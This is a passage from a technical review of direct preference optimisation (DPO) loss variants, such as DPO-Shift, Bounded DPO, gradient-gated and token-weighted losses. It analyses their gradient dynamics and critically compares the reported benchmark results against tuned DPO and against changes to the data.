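as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. The model and the pair determine the two gradients, and the loss determines only the numbers $a_w$ and $a_l$. In DPO, both equal $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

### When one probability rises and the other falls

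Let $G_w$ and $G_l$ be the lengths of the two gradients and $\rho$ the cosine of the angle between them, which is usually positive. For a very small step, the preferred response doesn't lose probability and the rejected one doesn't gain any if

$$\rho\,\frac{G_l}{G_w} \;\le\; \frac{a_w}{a_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{G_l}{G_w}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the *disentanglement band*. If the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the preferred one's and $\rho$ is 0.6, the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3. DPO's ratio is 1, so both probabilities fall. Halving the push on the rejected response raises the ratio to 2, so the preferred response's probability rises and the rejected one's falls. Cutting the push to a quarter raises the ratio to 4, and both probabilities rise.

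If the two gradients are equally long, DPO lies inside the band. It lowers the preferred response's probability only when the rejected response's gradient is more than $1/\rho$ times as long, which is more likely when the rejected response is long or improbable. The band also narrows as the gradients become more similar in direction. At a $\rho$ of 0.95, the ratio has to be within about 5% of $G_l/G_w$, so no loss of this kind can easily separate two nearly identical refusals. The condition covers one step on one pair and leaves out the effect of other pairs in the batch.

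Chen's team based a method called *reward calibration* on this condition. It estimates the two gradient lengths during training and rescales the pushes to keep the ratio near the middle of the band. With Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated DPO run looks faulty, because its scores on three of the benchmarks match those of a model that had collapsed under another loss to the second decimal, yet its school mathematics score is normal. Five other losses scored between 35.9 and 36.4 without calibration and gained at most 0.4 from it. With Qwen2.5 7B, calibration raised DPO's average from 44.8 to 45.3.

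### Adding an SFT term

The simplest way to raise $a_w$ is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Regularized preference optimisation (RPO) has this form. In the first worked example, the model could reach a DPO loss of 0.127 either by raising the preferred response or by letting both responses fall. When both fall, the DPO loss drops by 0.57, but the preferred log-probability drops by 4, which adds $4\alpha$, so the total loss rises whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.14. If the code averages the SFT term over the tokens of a 40-token response instead of summing it, the threshold is 40 times higher, at 5.7, so a developer can't copy a value of $\alpha$ from another codebase without checking whether that codebase sums or averages the term.

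DPO-Positive (DPOP), which the *Smaug* team proposed, adds a penalty only when the preferred response drops below its reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \lambda \max(0,\, -\beta\Delta_w)\big)$$

With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty in the example is 2.0, which cancels the margin and returns the loss to its starting value of 0.693. But if the rejected log-probability fell by a further 20, the loss would drop to 0.127 again. DPOP penalizes a fall in the preferred response's probability but does not rule it out, as *Rethinking DPO* notes.

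The SFT term has a different drawback, which is that its push never fades. At a beta of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 1, it pushes the preferred response up 20 times as hard as DPO does at the start, and 84 times as hard once the margin reaches 2.0. Training then consists mostly of imitating the preferred responses, which is harmful if they are worse than the model's own. A reversed label also does more damage, since the model keeps imitating the wrong answer. In a test with 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the term drove the preferred responses' probabilities towards 100% and moved a small Qwen model far from the reference, though using so many passes exaggerates the effect.

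Earlier results for the SFT term were mixed. It prevented the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues observed, but it cut DPO's AlpacaEval score by more than half in Pang's chat experiment. In the *ECHO* experiments, an SFT term only delayed the collapse.

### A smaller or bounded push

*DPO-Shift* leaves the preferred response alone and multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a constant $f$ slightly below 1:

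$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - f\,\beta\Delta_l\big)$$

The ratio $a_w/a_l$ becomes $1/f$. In the example with a band from 1.2 to 3.3, an $f$ of 0.8 gives a ratio of 1.25, which is just inside the band, but an $f$ of 0.95 gives about 1.05, which is too low.

The paper derives how one small step differs from a DPO step. The difference in the preferred log-probability is proportional to $1-f$ times the inner product of the two gradients, so a smaller $f$, which weakens the push on the rejected response, helps the preferred response when the gradients point in similar directions. The difference in the margin is proportional to $1-f$ times that inner product minus $G_l^2$. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs, the inner product was positive for 71% of pairs, and the inner product minus $G_l^2$ was negative for 82%. A smaller $f$ therefore usually protects the preferred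 response but reduces the margin. For the other 29% of pairs, it doesn't help the preferred response and may hurt it. With $f$ at 1.05, which strengthens the push, the model began to write unreadable text.

Protecting the preferred responses didn't reliably improve the answers. At an $f$ of 0.95, the typical probability of a token in a held-out preferred response was 22%, compared with 5% after DPO. But on MT-Bench, a chat test graded here by GPT-4o, this setting scored 6.44 with Llama 3 8B, below DPO's 6.51, and tied with DPO on Qwen 2 7B. An $f$ of 0.5 protects the preferred responses even more, but gave the lowest score for both models. The best setting for Llama, 0.9, scored 6.74. The researchers tried 16 constants and schedules on each model, and only 10 of the 32 runs beat the single DPO run.

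They also report that DPO-Shift beats DPO in direct comparisons when $f$ is close to 1. However, the judge had to consider how close each response came to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that keeps reference answers probable.

Bounded DPO, the method proposed in *Rethinking DPO*, limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability with a mixture:

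$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half of the reference probability. At a beta of 0.1, the rejected response can add at most 0.1 × log 2 (about 0.07) to the margin, so the rest has to come from the preferred response. The push on the rejected response starts at half of DPO's and falls to about 5% of DPO's once that response's log-probability has dropped by 3. For a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least half of its original probability.

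The table applies each loss to the two outcomes of the worked example.

| Loss | Start | Preferred rises, rejected falls | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | 40.69 | 30.13 | 44.13 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.693 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.153 | 0.198 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.295 | 0.872 |

Bounded DPO and the SFT term both give the bad outcome a higher loss than no training would, while DPO-Shift gives it a loss only slightly higher than that of the good outcome.

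*Rethinking DPO* compares four of these losses on Qwen2.5 models, using IFEval and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO has the highest score in every column, 1.6 to 2.5 points above DPO. Each score comes from one training run, and because IFEval has 541 prompts, chance alone can move a score on it by about two points. Bounded DPO's consistent lead is encouraging, but the order of the other losses changes from column to column.

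### A push that fades on improbable responses

DPO-Shift weakens the push on every rejected response equally, and Bounded DPO weakens it according to how far the response has fallen since the reference model. Neither takes account of how improbable the response was to begin with, which is what matters for squeezing. In Gradient-Gated DPO, Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's change in log-probability by a gate:

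$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w - g\,\Delta_l]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities under the current model, and training treats $g$ as a constant. For the 30-token couplet with a log-probability of −95, $s$ is 0.04 and the gate is 0.05, so DPO barely pushes the couplet down. For a plain 30-token answer with a log-probability of −20, $s$ is 0.51 and the gate is practically 1. The gate also slows the growth of the margin inside the loss, so the pair keeps a larger weight and the loss pushes the preferred response up for longer.

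These are the changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M, trained on HH-RLHF with a beta of 0.1. The first column leaves out beta.

| Loss | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The gate removed nearly all of the damage to unrelated responses, and it raised the probability of preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But IPO, which has a fixed target for the margin, achieved roughly four-fifths of each improvement at the same final margin. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stopping at a smaller margin. A developer could also do this with a higher beta or shorter training, but Mouiche and Bahi didn't test either.

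A second version of the gate casts some doubt on the explanation. It uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities instead of their mean. With the default settings, it never reduces the push below 44% of full strength, while the first version can reduce it almost to zero. Yet the second version protected preferred responses slightly better. Averaged over training, both versions kept around 60–70% of the push. A run that multiplied every rejected response's term by about 0.65 would show how much of the protection depends on reducing the push on improbable responses in particular.

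The problem also varies by model. Under plain DPO, LLaMA-7B's preferred responses lost only 0.06 on HH-RLHF and gained 1.1 on UltraFeedback, so there was little decline to correct. The evidence on answer quality is limited. Judge models preferred the gated model in 52–69% of comparisons, but these covered only 30 prompts, and answers from both kinds of model often contained repetitive loops.

### Sparing the good parts of a rejected response

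A rejected answer to a mathematics problem may contain nine correct steps and one mistake, and DPO pushes all ten down. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) give each rejected token its own weight:

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The score $s_t$ is the inner product of the token's gradient with either the gradient of the preferred response or the average gradient of all preferred responses in the dataset, whichever product is larger. A high score means that pushing the token down would also work against learning the preferred responses, so the token gets a low weight. In one rejected answer that classified chemical oxides, "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

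Dutulescu's team trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on 209,000 of the Olmo pairs. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.02, but the comparison is confounded because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times higher. The team also tried seven values of beta at the same learning rate. DPO did best at 0.02, and the DPO-trained model lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, where its average of 47.82 beat DPO's best result. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's average by six times its original lead over DPO.

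The formula also weakens the push in general. The ratio inside the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the average is 0.489. To separate this effect from the choice of tokens, the team ran two controls at a beta of 0.002:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
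| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Halving the push everywhere was enough to prevent the collapse seen with DPO. Choosing the tokens added another 2.1 points, and more than half of that came from HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. A gain on code makes sense because a failing program may share most of its lines with a correct one. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but a developer can reuse the weights.

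### Comparisons with tuned DPO

Except for GAW-PO, which was tested with a beta sweep, most of these methods were compared with DPO at a single setting. This matters because a new loss can amount to DPO with a different beta. In Balanced DPO, for example, Ma and colleagues multiply the two implicit rewards by weights that sum to one. The preferred response's weight is the rejected response's log-probability divided by the sum of both log-probabilities. For log-probabilities of −40 and −42, the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, so the loss is almost the same as DPO with half the beta. With SafeRLHF data, Balanced DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's safety rate from 68.2% to 86.2%. Without a DPO run at half the beta, it is unclear how much of this large gain comes from rebalancing.

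Broader comparisons find small differences between losses. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 DPO variants, each used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times. It estimates that changing the loss shifts results by about one percentage point, compared with about 10 for training paradigm and 50 for model size, and concludes that plain DPO is a safe choice. In the GAW-PO experiments, IPO, KTO and SimPO all scored slightly lower than DPO on average. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found no consistent advantage for IPO, KTO, ORPO or CPO on two tasks that involve writing product reviews.

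A loss change that has an effect of one point on a healthy run can have a much larger effect on a failing one. For example, DPO is unusable at a beta of 0.002, but either gradient-based or uniform weights make it usable. A loss change is therefore most useful to a developer whose training logs or outputs already show a problem, although raising beta is a simpler first step.

### Which faults in the pairs a loss can offset

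These methods address different kinds of poor data. DPO-Shift helps with pairs whose gradients are similar, but its benefit is limited because the band closes as the gradients become identical. The gate is designed for rejected responses that the model is very unlikely to write. Token weights suit pairs that share much correct content. None of these methods corrects a reversed label or removes an irrelevant cue such as bold type, and a loss that raises the preferred response's probability more strongly also teaches the model more of that response's traits.

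The evidence on responses that the dataset doesn't cover comes from toy models. *Rethinking DPO* used four prompts with four possible responses each, two of them absent from the data. DPO and DPOP left too much probability on some absent responses, while Bounded DPO and the SFT term did not. Ma and colleagues trained on 20 prompts with 20 responses and hid up to 40% of the combinations. DPO's average reward was 4.28 with nothing hidden, 3.98 with 20% hidden and 4.71 with 40% hidden, so missing responses did no clear harm. Ma and colleagues suspect the problem arises only in extreme examples like Xu's and has more to do with how PPO constrains the model than with the form of the loss. No one has yet compared these losses on a language model while varying how far the pairs are from the model's own output.

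### Changing the pairs instead

The opposing view is that improving the data would help more than changing the loss. Djuhera and colleagues kept DPO fixed and scored 2 to 2.5 points higher with a smaller, curated mixture than with the Tülu 3 data. Pan and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.7 points by using better preferred responses while holding the quality gap roughly constant. Both gains are larger than the one point attributed to the loss, although the models and benchmarks differ.

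In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) select prompts by how much the predicted preferences vary across pairs of responses to the same prompt. If the responses are all about equally good, every predicted preference is near 50% and the variance is close to zero. They prove that such a prompt can produce only a small DPO gradient. In one experiment with UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them.

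Changing only the rejected responses can also affect results. In the product-review study, the preferred response was a user's own review. With plain DPO, using other users' real reviews as the rejected responses, instead of machine-written ones, raised the word overlap with the target review from 0.332 to 0.360. CoPE, a different personalisation method, scored slightly lower on that measure with real reviews, so the better source of rejected responses may depend on how the training uses them.

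Few studies directly compare changing the data with changing the loss, because most vary one and hold the other fixed. In the two comparisons described earlier, by Razin's team and Pang's, filtering the pairs worked better than adding an SFT term, although in Pang's experiment plain DPO on all the pairs did better than both.
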